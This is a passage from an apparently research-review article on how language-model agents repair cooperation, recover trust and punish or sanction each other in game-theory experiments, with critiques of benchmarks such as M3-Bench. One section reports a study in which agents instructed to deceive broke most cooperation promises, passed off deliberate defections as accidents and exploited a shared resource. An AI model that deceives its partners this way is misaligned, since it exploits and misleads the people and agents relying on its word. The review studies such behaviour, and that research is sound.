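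| Mistral Large 3 | 48% / 21% | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% / 3% |

The relationship between free apologies and later cooperation differed by model. After betraying its partner, Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't, while its partner cooperated 76% of the time with an apology and 46% without one. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often if it apologised (49%) than if it didn't (94%). It also regularly apologised after its partner had exploited it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every defection of their own, so there is no comparison group for them.

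The best evidence that payment helps comes from Gemini in the second experiment. Gemini cooperated after all 30 of its apologies. Its partner cooperated after all 8 apologies that came with payment, but after only 4 of the 22 that didn't. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. With Claude, both agents cooperated less often after paid apologies (3 of 14) than after unpaid ones (9 of 16), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Mistral always paid after betraying a cooperator, but its partner cooperated in only 1 of 30 cases.

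Payment therefore accompanied repair in two models but not in the other two. Even the Gemini result does not show that payment caused the cooperation. The agents chose when to pay, so the paid cases may have differed from the unpaid ones in their penalties or in what the message promised. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations. The payments changed only the penalties stated in the prompt, since the experiment ended after the next move and no further score depended on them.

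Some agents may have misunderstood the game, in which the options were labelled A and B and A meant defection. In all 30 cases of the second experiment, Mistral responded to being exploited by apologising, recommending that both agents choose A as a way to cooperate, and choosing A itself. Claude sometimes made the same recommendation, and in one case it spent 2 points, proposed that both play A, and then both agents defected. If two agents choose A because they mistake it for the cooperative option, they have coordinated successfully, but the outcome is recorded as a failed repair.

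The size of the payment may also matter. After a lone defection the penalties were 0 and 10, so a payment of 5 made them equal. Gemini paid 5 on average, and in one message it described the payment as sharing the penalty equally. Mistral paid 3.5 on average, which left its partner with a penalty nearly twice as large as Mistral's. An exploited agent that dislikes inequality might accept Gemini's payment and reject Mistral's, but amount and model varied together in this experiment. Researchers could separate their effects by assigning messages and payments at random, including payments without an apology.

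Research on people suggests that the repair needed also depends on how severe the breach is. According to the review *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), an apology and an explanation are enough after a machine's minor breach of trust, but a severe breach calls for real compensation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, the partner made amends without words by cutting its quantity, which left it with a profit of about 22 when it could have earned about 32.

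### Recovery through reliable behaviour

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a partner can win back trust through reliable behaviour alone. Three copies of a model and a scripted agent, D, had to escape from a room. Each held one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escaped if one agent volunteered the correct answers to all four. A volunteer who gave a wrong answer died, and if nobody volunteered, one agent died at random. Each agent started with four coins and could spend one to check a teammate's puzzle. After a successful escape, each survivor's score was the number of coins it had left.

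Chen interpreted fewer checks as more trust and compared each model with a version that had no memory of earlier games. Over eleven games, D either was always right or gave wrong answers in predetermined games. It never apologised or paid. The table shows the average number of checks per game. The last column covers the ten games after D failed in the first.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
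|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The first four models checked far less when D was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking barely changed. GPT-5.4-mini's drop was small, and Chen's results table lists it as statistically significant, but the appendix lists it as not significant.

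A rough measure of recovery is the reduction in checks after an early failure divided by the reduction with a perfect partner. It is 100% for Sonnet, 78% for Opus, 68% for GPT-5.1 and zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept checking as much as if it had no memory. Chen concludes that one early failure keeps checking well above the level for a reliable partner, but Sonnet's average shows no such effect.

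The models also differed in whose work they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D's puzzle, compared with 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, compared with 3%. Opus and Sonnet kept spreading their checks across the team.

Chen also found that two failures in a row left more suspicion than two failures far apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so the timing mainly affected whom the models checked. The comparison is biased towards Chen's conclusion, because the average for the spread-out failures includes games 2 to 4, before the second failure.

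D's failures were mistakes that brought D no advantage, so these results are about confidence in a partner's competence. Recovery from a deliberate betrayal could be quite different. Lasting suspicion still lowered scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score fell from 3.79 coins with a perfect D to 2.53 when D failed once at the start, while Sonnet's fell only from 3.08 to 2.86.

### Returning to an exploitative partner

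Suppose A always cooperates, while B repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and then defects in the third. Over ten rounds, cooperation breaks down three times and is restored each time, so the repair rate is 1. The delay is one round, shorter than in the ten-round record, but A earns 21 points and B earns 36.

A might still be right to stay. If B cooperates in a share *s* of rounds, A earns 3*s* points a round by always returning, which is more than the 1 point from mutual defection when *s* is above 1/3. At *s* = 1/4, A would do better to end the relationship, but its repair rate in a long game would still be 1.

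High repair scores therefore do not prove relational investment, which means accepting a loss now for the sake of a better future. In this example, cooperation never lasts more than two rounds after a repair, however often A returns. To help identify such cases, researchers could take the rate at which an agent returns after its partner has made amends and subtract the rate at which it returns when the partner has not. For an agent that always returns, the difference is 0. For the exploited Gemini agents, with payment counted as amends, it is 8/8 − 4/22 = 0.82.

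Amends have to be large enough to make exploitation unprofitable. In the main version of Ufeoshi and colleagues' game, betraying a cooperator reduces an agent's penalty from 2 to 0. An agent that betrays its partner and then pays 1 point still gains 1 point, and could repeat this every round. Any payment above 2 makes the betrayal a net loss.

An exploitative agent can send cooperative messages without giving anything up. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, agents instructed to deceive failed to follow through on 84% of their signals of cooperation, compared with 1.1% for agents with neutral instructions. Some of the deceivers' messages described a deliberate defection as an accident. In a two-player game, the victim can respond by refusing to cooperate, but in a game where four agents maintained a shared resource, three benevolent agents had no way to stop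 one deceiver from harvesting it. The deceiver earned 7.13 points a round with messages and 3.76 without them, while the other three each earned 1.38 with messages and 2.14 without.

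## Norm enforcement and sanctions

In that shared-resource game, the three benevolent agents lacked sanctions. A sanction is an action that lowers another agent's payoff in response to what that agent did, and it often lowers the payoff of the agent that imposes it too. Agents can use sanctions, or the threat of them, to enforce a shared norm such as contributing to a common pool.

### Sanctions and other harmful acts

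In a record of play, sanctions can look like retaliation, exclusion or aggression. Retaliation can enforce a rule, but an agent may also retaliate without caring about rules, and an agent can enforce a rule without having been harmed itself. Exclusion, or refusing to deal with someone, is a sanction if the reason is the other's conduct, as when traders boycott a cheat. But when agents in Rehm's shrinking lake voted to expel members because there were too few fish, the expelled members need not have done anything wrong. Aggression is harm done without an offence to punish, as when an agent destroys a rival's points to finish ahead of it.

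Experimenters can distinguish sanctions from aggression by subtracting the rate at which an agent harms rule-followers from the rate at which it harms rule-breakers. An aggressive agent harms both at similar rates, so it scores near 0.

Self-interest can be ruled out as the motive for a sanction only if the punisher loses points by imposing it. B's defection in round 5 of the ten-round record does not meet this condition, since it earned B 5 points instead of 3. Many experiments therefore add a separate action whose only effect is to lower the payoffs of both the punisher and the target.

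### Who pays to punish

When punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, each group member does better if someone else punishes. Suppose that in the five-agent public goods game, four agents contribute all 10 units and the fifth contributes nothing. The free-rider earns 22.8, compared with 16 if it had contributed. If agents can spend 1 unit to remove 3 from another, one contributor can spend 3 units to cut the free-rider's payoff to 13.8, which makes free-riding unprofitable.

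If the free-rider then contributes in the next round, each of the other four earns 16 instead of 12.8. After that round, the punisher, who spent 3 units, is 0.2 ahead and the other three are 3.2 ahead, so each of the four would rather someone else did the punishing. Economists call this the second-order problem, because players are tempted to free-ride on punishment as well as on contributions. In a known last round, the punisher loses the 3 units because there is no later round in which to recover them.

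Punishers can gain from enforcing a rule if they keep the fine. In M3-Bench's inspection game, one player can gain 4 points by breaking a rule, and the other can spend 1 point to inspect. An inspector that catches a violation collects a fine of 6 points, for a net gain of 5.

### What people do

Many people punish even when it brings them no return. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had each member of a four-person group decide how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Participants then saw one another's contributions and could pay 1 token to make another member lose 3. They met new people in every round, so punishers could not benefit from their targets' later contributions.

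Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran a similar game with fixed groups in 16 cities (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008). *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) draws a benchmark from the two studies: people contributed an average of 3.0 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it.

That benchmark does not hold everywhere. In some of the cities Herrmann studied, people punished generous contributors about as heavily as free-riders, a pattern called antisocial punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. One explanation is that punished free-riders take revenge on cooperators.

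### Measuring sanctions

Several measures describe how an agent punishes, and one describes whether the punishment works. The table applies them to B's defection in round 5, which is treated here as a sanction for A's defection in round 4.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency per round | Sanctions divided by rounds | 1/10 |
| Frequency per opportunity | Sanctions divided by violations that the agent could still answer | 1/1 |
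| Cost | What the punisher would have earned that round without the sanction, minus what it earned | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Targeting | Share of sanctions that fall on an agent that broke the rule | 1/1 |
| Proportionality | Points the target lost, divided by the points its violation cost others | 3/3 = 1 |
| Deterrence effectiveness | Reduction in violations that the sanction causes | Unknown |

B punished in only one of the ten rounds, but that was its only opportunity, because no round followed A's second defection. The negative cost means that B gained by punishing. In group games, where agents choose how much to contribute instead of just keeping or breaking a rule, researchers often measure targeting by fitting a line to the punishment each agent receives against the amount it contributes. A negative slope means that low contributors receive more punishment, and a steeper one means that punishment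 rises faster as contributions fall.

The record cannot show that B's punishment deterred A from defecting. A and B chose at the same time in round 5, so A returned to cooperation before it saw the punishment. A then cooperated for four more rounds, but it might have done so anyway. Its defection in round 10, when B could no longer respond, suggests that the threat of punishment may have held it back until then, but an agent that had always planned to defect in the last round would have made the same move.

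To measure deterrence, an experimenter could have a scripted partner decide at random whether to punish each unprovoked defection or overlook it. Deterrence effectiveness would then be

*E* = (share of overlooked violations that the agent repeats) − (share of punished violations that it repeats),

with repeats counted over the same number of later rounds. If agents repeated 22 of 40 overlooked violations and 10 of 40 punished ones, *E* would be 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30.

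This measures the effect of a punishment that has already happened. To measure the effect of the threat, the experimenter would compare two sets of games that are identical except that agents in one set know that others can punish, while in the other set nobody can. The inspection game allows a finer test because the experimenter can vary the chance of an inspection, *q*. Breaking the rule is worth 4 − 6*q*, so an agent that cares only about its payoff should break it when *q* is below 2/3. The experimenter could announce a 50% chance in some games and an 80% chance in others, then compare how often agents break the rule.

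M3-Bench scores deterrence by how much violations change when the inspector inspects. If the two players choose at the same time, as is usual in inspection games, an inspection cannot affect the violation it uncovers.

### What a low count can mean

Punishment frequency is ambiguous by itself because at least three kinds of group never punish.

| Group | Violations | Punishments | If nobody could punish any more |
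|---|---|---|---|
| Members would follow the rule anyway | None | None | Still no violations |
| The threat deters every violation | None | None | Violations begin |
| Nobody enforces the rule | Many | None | No change |

Counting violations identifies the group without enforcement, as on Moltbook, where agents rarely downvoted even the worst content. Distinguishing the other two groups requires an intervention, such as removing the option to punish. Adding a scripted free-rider would also show whether members are willing to punish.

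This ambiguity affects M3-Bench, where a higher retaliation rate raises an agent's behaviour score in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a higher punishment frequency lowers it in a governance game. Five agents play the governance game for eight periods. In each period they vote on a minimum contribution of 0, 2 or 4 units and on a punishment multiplier of 0, 1 or 2. They then contribute up to 10 units each and can pay 1 unit to reduce another agent's payoff by the multiplier.

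Retaliation is one of six equally weighted indicators for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. By defecting in round 5, B raised its retaliation rate from 0 to 1 and slightly lowered its scores for cooperation and steadiness. The defection added about 11 points to B's score out of 100, leaving aside payoff efficiency, which would need a further assumption.

Opposite signs are defensible. In a two-player game, refusing to cooperate is the only protection against a partner that keeps defecting. In the governance game, each punishment with a multiplier of 2 destroys 3 units of the group's payoff, including the punisher's cost, so a group that sustains contributions with less punishment is better off. Xie and colleagues also state that they do not intend higher scores to be better in every respect.

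But that case supports punishment frequency only as a measure of waste. As a measure of norm enforcement, it gives a perfect score to agents that ignore every free-rider, and to a group that has made punishment pointless by voting for a multiplier of 0. The retaliation rate has the opposite problem, since an agent that always defects gets a perfect score. The benchmark's formulas for contribution and compliance also appear to use only the agent's own contributions. An agent that pays to discipline a free-rider would then lower its own score and raise the free-rider's, which recreates the second-order problem in the scoring.

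M3-Bench's treatment of exclusion is harder to defend. In its trust game on a network, an agent loses marks when it stops sending money to a partner, even if that partner returned nothing. Yet in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns marks for defecting after its partner defects, which is much the same response.

The benchmark scores bluffing in poker better than it scores punishment. An agent's bluffing score is highest when it bets with the worst card a third of the time, as optimal play requires, and falls if it bluffs more or less often. Nobody knows how much punishment is optimal, but the benchmark could report violations, punishments per violation and targeting separately.

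### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether language models would choose to join a group that allowed sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose a group with or without sanctions, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6, the same factor as in M3-Bench.

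Agents then received another 20 tokens. Those in the group with sanctions could spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or take 3 tokens away from them. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody did. The prompts gave agents no goal, and agents got new labels every round, so they could not reward or punish the same individual from one round to the next.

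The table compares the models with the human participants in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The last column follows from the payoffs, as explained below.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Punishment tokens per member per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | Near 0 (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
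| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 3.8 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 1.1 |
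| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 3.0 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate less than traditional ones and that all the models, unlike people, prefer rewards to punishment. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning come from single runs.

The ratio of punishments to rewards doesn't show how much the agents punished. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment costs 1 token and destroys 3 more. The average payoff per agent is therefore 40 + 0.6*c* − 4*p*, where *c* is the average contribution and *p* is the number of punishment tokens assigned per agent. Solving for *p* and dividing by the share of agents that could punish gives the last column. Llama and o3-mini with medium reasoning punished about equally often, although their ratios differ twelvefold. If the ratio counts tokens, Llama's is so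 low because its agents also gave about 18 reward tokens each per round.

The large number of rewards may reflect exchange more than enforcement. One o1-preview agent began rewarding the other members in round 8 and received 12 reward tokens that round and 19 in the next, which it described as the others reciprocating. Because the agents' labels changed every round, they could not repay particular individuals, so this would be a form of generalized exchange.

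The threat of punishment does not seem to explain the high contributions either. One Llama agent described the unused power to punish as crucial for maintaining cooperation, but when the experimenters reduced the loss per punishment from 3 tokens to 1, Llama agents still contributed 18.8 tokens on average. GPT-4o-mini agents never free-rode, although they chose the group without sanctions about 40% of the time. Comparing the two groups would not show whether the threat raised contributions, because agents chose their own group and those inclined to contribute may have preferred sanctions.

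Punishment could also drive agents away. An o1-mini agent joined the group with sanctions in round 1 and contributed 10 tokens. Punishment from the others left it with a loss of about 10.7 tokens. It then moved to the group without sanctions, contributed nothing, and later cited this loss as its reason for staying there. In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, people increasingly moved from the group without sanctions to the group with them.

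Framing also mattered for o1-mini. In a single run that described the game as a community project and the group with sanctions as "accountable", its free-riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7%.

### Punishment without more cooperation

Teo tested punishment more directly by running the same game with and without it. Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Agents played in groups of four for ten rounds, with Fehr and Gächter's prices for punishment. In the table, the targeting slope is the change in punishment received for each extra token contributed. The last column is the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

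| Players | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Targeting slope | Received–given correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – | – |

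Agents contributed slightly less with punishment than without it at every model size. In three of the six models, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model punished low contributors instead.

Teo connects the models' behaviour to level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason about one another. On this account, a language model uses a fixed level of reasoning that depends on the type of game, and doesn't learn from earlier rounds. Even when the prompt announced the final round, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount. An agent that considers the future so little would be hard to deter with sanctions.

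A simpler explanation is that the prompts for the contribution decision, which Teo's appendix prints in full, never mention that other players can punish. An agent could at most have noticed that its earnings were lower than expected. If that is the explanation, the experiment hardly tested the threat of punishment.

The prompt for the punishment decision left out even more. It listed what each member had put "in the pot", but not the fact that contributions benefit the group. A model that saw only this text had no clear reason to regard a high contributor as generous, which may explain some of the apparently antisocial punishment. The prompt also omitted how much punishment each agent had received earlier, so a correlation between −0.13 and 0.12 is about what one would expect even from a vengeful model.

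Teo argues that the antisocial pattern cannot be revenge because it appeared in round 1, before anyone had received punishment. The 1.5B and 14B models did show the pattern in round 1, with slopes of 1.41 and 1.04. But the 7B model's slope in that round was −0.54, so it began by punishing low contributors.

The changes in contributions may also be mostly noise. When Teo relabelled the punishment as a "fee", the 7B model's final contribution was 16.03, slightly above its level without punishment. The 14B model's final contribution ranged from 5.92 to 10.70 depending on the label, a wider gap than any difference between playing with and without punishment. The software also recorded a zero for any punishment decision it could not read, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded.

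However, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a larger comparison of eleven models, points in the same direction. Agents spent points to punish in a median of 97% of runs, at a median of 2.5 points per agent per round. Contributions tended to fall further in models whose agents spent more on punishment (rank correlation −0.84). Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

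This is stronger evidence that the models fail to use punishment as people do, but it does not show that punishing lowered contributions. Falling contributions could also lead agents to punish one another more, which would produce the same correlation. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could add punishments at random and see whether contributions fall afterwards.

### Punishment by uninvolved observers

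In third-party punishment, an agent gives up some of its own resources to punish someone who has mistreated another person. The punisher has no injury of its own to avenge, so third-party punishment tests norm enforcement better than retaliation does.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, gave five models and 54 people a task with 60 trials. In each trial, the participant observed one player divide $30 with another. The participant could accept the division and receive $10, or punish the divider by giving up part of the $10 to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished less when the division was fairer and when punishing cost more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to this pattern, though they punished very unfair divisions more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair divisions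 at almost any cost. Llama 3 punished often but varied its response less from case to case, and Qwen 2.5 rarely punished at all.

The task measures whether agents are willing to punish and how the price of punishing affects that willingness. Punishment could not deter anyone because every trial involved new players. Observers could not match the penalty to the offence either, since punishing always removed everything the divider had kept. The agents' prompts gave them traits such as empathic concern and moral identity, so some of the punishment may reflect the assigned character.

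*Outraged AI* (2025) used a similar task, with prices from 0 to 9 points, and asked the models to report their emotions. It concludes that language models give emotion priority over cost, which fits DeepSeek's behaviour in Zhou and colleagues' task better than GPT-4o's. However, a reported emotion may only be the model's description of how an observer would usually feel.

Comparing injured agents with observers would show how much an agent's own loss affects its decision to punish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a task for each role. In the injured party's task, both players start with 100 points and can give away 50, which the game doubles. The model gives and its partner doesn't, which leaves the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then spend 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. No further round follows, so a model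 that maximizes only its own points never punishes. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion, the model punishes if its envy parameter *α* is above 0.25, because punishing reduces the gap from 150 points to 126. Punishment in such a task may therefore reflect an aversion to being behind, with no norm involved.

Reputation may help solve the second-order problem. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) recreated a human experiment with language-model agents. In the original experiment, people placed more trust in observers who had paid to punish, and sent them more money in a trust game. The simulated agents did the same, but the estimated effect was 9.00, compared with 16.46 for people. Punishers thus recover some of their cost from someone other than the victim, as in generalized exchange. The simulated agents punished 16% less when punishment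 was private, a difference the study attributes to concern for reputation.

### Why the results conflict

Agents punished readily in the third-party tasks and in most runs of the eleven-model comparison, but in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* they mostly gave rewards. The available choices probably explain part of this difference. Observers in the third-party tasks could only punish an unfair division or let it stand, whereas agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* could also reward high contributors for the same price. But people in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment had both options and still punished more than they rewarded, so the choices alone do not explain why the models mostly gave rewards.

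Punishment may affect people and models differently mainly because they behave differently without it. People's contributions usually fall towards zero without punishment, so it can prevent a large decline. In the eleven-model comparison, seven models ended the ordinary public goods game contributing more than at the start, three ended where they began, and one declined. Such groups have much less decline to prevent, and much of the punishment in them may fall on agents that are already contributing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, GPT-4o-mini's agents assigned about three punishment tokens each per round although none of them free-rode. This explanation fits Teo's largest model less well, because that model contributed only about 8 of 20 tokens without punishment and no more with it.

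A fair test of whether punishment works would need to start with a group whose contributions are falling, for example because scripted free-riders were added. The contribution prompt would also have to state that others can punish, and agents would have to see who was punished and for what.

The option to punish did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, but that experiment ran over multiple generations with selection between them, while Teo's agents played a single ten-round game. Selection could spread strategies that do well under the threat of punishment, even if no individual agent changes its behaviour after being penalised.

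## Combining the measures into a profile of an agent

Single measures such as punishment frequency or the Gini coefficient can mislead, so researchers combine several into a profile, a set of scores meant to describe how an agent behaves across many situations. Xie and colleagues built M3-Bench to produce such profiles. They interpret its scores using social exchange theory and the Big Five, a psychological model that describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

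### Games, players and judge

The 24 games form four levels of six games each. The first level has single-round games for two players, such as the ultimatum game. The second has longer relationships between two players, including lending and insurance. In the third, groups share resources or vote on rules. The fourth adds hidden information, as in auctions and Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards.

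Eleven models from late 2025 played 50 games against each opponent. Fifty people recruited through a Chinese crowdsourcing platform also played all 24 games, which took each person 10 to 12 hours over several days. They earned 25 yuan an hour regardless of their points.

M3-Bench scores each player on its actions, its stated reasons and its messages. Software computes the action score directly from the moves. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that is also one of the eleven contestants, judges the reasons and messages. It rates how strongly the stated reasons express each of eight features, such as self-interest, forgiveness and planning ahead. It gives each message one of the 15 labels and rates the message's clarity, credibility, persuasiveness and consistency with the sender's actions. The judge rates every text five times, and the software keeps the median.

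### From a record of play to a score

Indicators come in different units, so the software first rescales each one to run from 0 to 1:

*x̃* = (*x* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*),

where *x* is the raw value and *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest values that count. Anything below *L* becomes 0, and anything above *U* becomes 1. Xie and colleagues then choose a direction for each indicator. If they want a lower value to score better, the software uses 1 − *x̃*. The action score is the plain average of the results.

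The repeated prisoner's dilemma has six indicators. One of them, payoff efficiency, is the pair's total payoff divided by the 60 points they would earn by cooperating in every round. The scores for the ten-round record are as follows.

| Indicator | Better if | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | Higher | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Retaliation rate | Higher | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiveness after the partner's return to cooperation | Higher | 1 | 1 |
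| Defection in the last two rounds | Lower | 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Changes of action | Lower | 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 | 1 − 2/9 = 0.78 |
| Payoff efficiency | Higher | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average | | 0.65 | 0.94 |

On the 0 to 100 scale that Xie and colleagues use in their tables, A scores 65 and B scores 94. The order seems right, since A started the conflict and betrayed B at the end. But A's 65 is much closer to the bottom of the realistic range than it looks, because in the same game a script that chooses at random scores 50 and a script that always defects scores 47. The constant defector never cooperates, but it gets full marks for retaliating and for never changing its action.

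The software calculates an overall score by weighting the three views equally, then averaging over opponents and games. Xie and colleagues tried four other weightings, including one that used actions alone. The new rankings stayed close to the original, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.93 (1 means the same order), and the top three models did not change. These results support the equal weighting but do not test the choice of indicators or their directions, which stayed fixed.

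### The consistency score

An agent may act, reason and talk in ways that do not fit together. M3-Bench measures this with the standard deviation of the three scores. If *b*, *r* and *c* are the scores for actions, stated reasons and messages on a scale from 0 to 1, and *m* is their average, then

*σ* = √[((*b* − *m*)² + (*r* − *m*)² + (*c* − *m*)²) / 3].

A low *σ* means high consistency. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a reasoning model, scored 0.92 for actions, 0.97 for reasons and 0.72 for messages. The average is 0.87, and the three scores differ from it by 0.05, 0.10 and −0.15. The squares of these differences add up to 0.035. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a *σ* of 0.108, the highest of any player in that game.

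The appendix also gives a second formula for *σ*, which averages the differences between pairs of scores. For the same model, the differences are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.25, so *σ* is 0.167. With three scores, this value is always about 1.4 to 1.6 times the value from the first formula. The two formulas would rank models in nearly the same order, but a cutoff chosen for one would be wrong for the other.

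The published consistency labels do not follow a single cutoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Xie and colleagues rate GPT-5.1's consistency as "very high" with a *σ* of 0.033, but people's as only "high" with a lower *σ* of 0.029. Speciale's 0.108 counts as low consistency, yet a sample report on the same game describes 0.11 as medium. For new data, Xie and colleagues suggest setting the cutoffs at the 25th and 75th percentiles, which would label a quarter of all games inconsistent however well the agents' words matched their actions.

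A more basic problem with reading *σ* as honesty is that the three scores measure different things, so they can differ without any contradiction. An agent that keeps every promise but writes vague messages may score 95 for actions and 70 for messages. An agent that threatens its partner, carries out the threat and explains why may score 60 on all three, which gives a perfect *σ* of 0. Averaging can also hide contradictions. If an agent's reasons scored 40 points above its actions in half its games and 40 below in the other half, the two averages would be equal. A direct count of broken promises is better evidence of dishonesty.

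### Strong reasons, weak messages

The main finding is that reasoning models score high on their stated reasons and low on their messages, a pattern Xie and colleagues call "overthink–undercommunicate". The table shows the published scores averaged over all 24 games.

| Player | Actions | Stated reasons | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 85.3 | 94.2 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5 pro | 88.0 | 93.4 | 74.5 |
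| Gemini-3 Deep Think | 85.9 | 91.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 86.8 | 86.1 | 83.9 |
| Grok-4.1 | 84.6 | 83.1 | 81.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 81.1 | 81.7 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 80.1 |
| People | 83.0 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

The best evidence that extended reasoning causes the gap comes from the two Gemini entries. According to the list of model settings, both used the same underlying model, with thinking switched on only for Deep Think. Deep Think's reasons scored 5.2 points higher and its messages 8.9 points lower. Its actions hardly changed, so the extra reasoning did not make it play better by the benchmark's standard.

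The pattern does not hold for every model that reasons, however. Grok-4.1 has built-in reasoning, and Kimi-K2-Thinking ran with thinking enabled, but Xie and colleagues placed both in other groups. Grok's gap between reasons and messages was only 1.2 points. Kimi's was also about 1 point over the first three levels, but 18 points in the games with hidden information. The gap also appears outside reasoning models. In an earlier version of the study, from January 2026, the older model Mistral Nemo scored 85 for reasons and 45 for messages in a poker game. The same account of gradual opportunism is about Llama 3.1 70B in that version and about Kimi in the current one, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a finding about Kimi.

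Low scores for messages need not be a weakness. In Kuhn poker, the three models that Xie and colleagues class as reasoning models scored between 50 and 60 for messages, their lowest or nearly lowest results. A player who reveals its card to the opponent will lose money, so a model that reasons carefully about its own payoff may reveal less. To test this, an experimenter could compare the gap between games where the players' interests coincide and games where they conflict.

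### Comparing models with people

In M3-Bench, whether people were more consistent than models depended on the game. In Kuhn poker, people had the lowest *σ* (0.016), followed by Claude Opus 4.5 (0.029). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Claude (0.012) and three other models scored lower than people (0.029). Averaged over all 24 games, *σ* was 0.032 for people, 0.026 for Claude and 0.024 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

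Even these comparisons are uncertain, because a person's *σ* and a model's *σ* may not measure the same thing. Although Xie and colleagues report a reasoning score for people in every game, their list of data collected from participants includes choices, payoffs, response times and chat messages, but no written reasons. It is therefore unclear what the judge read to score people.

### From indicators to exchange constructs

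A table in the appendix links the six exchange constructs to evidence from each view. For trust, the evidence includes sincere reasons and clear commitments in messages, as well as actions such as keeping promises. But Xie and colleagues do not publish scores by construct. In their sample profile of GPT-5 pro, they cover social exchange in one sentence, describing reciprocity and foresight as strong and commitment as less reliable. Readers can look up how a model did in the ultimatum game, but they cannot compare two models on fairness or trust.

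The indicators used in the games also differ from those listed for the constructs. The appendix names the Gini coefficient as a measure of fairness, but none of the 24 games uses it to calculate a score. Several games measure how equal the payoffs are, although fairness is defined as reward in proportion to contribution.

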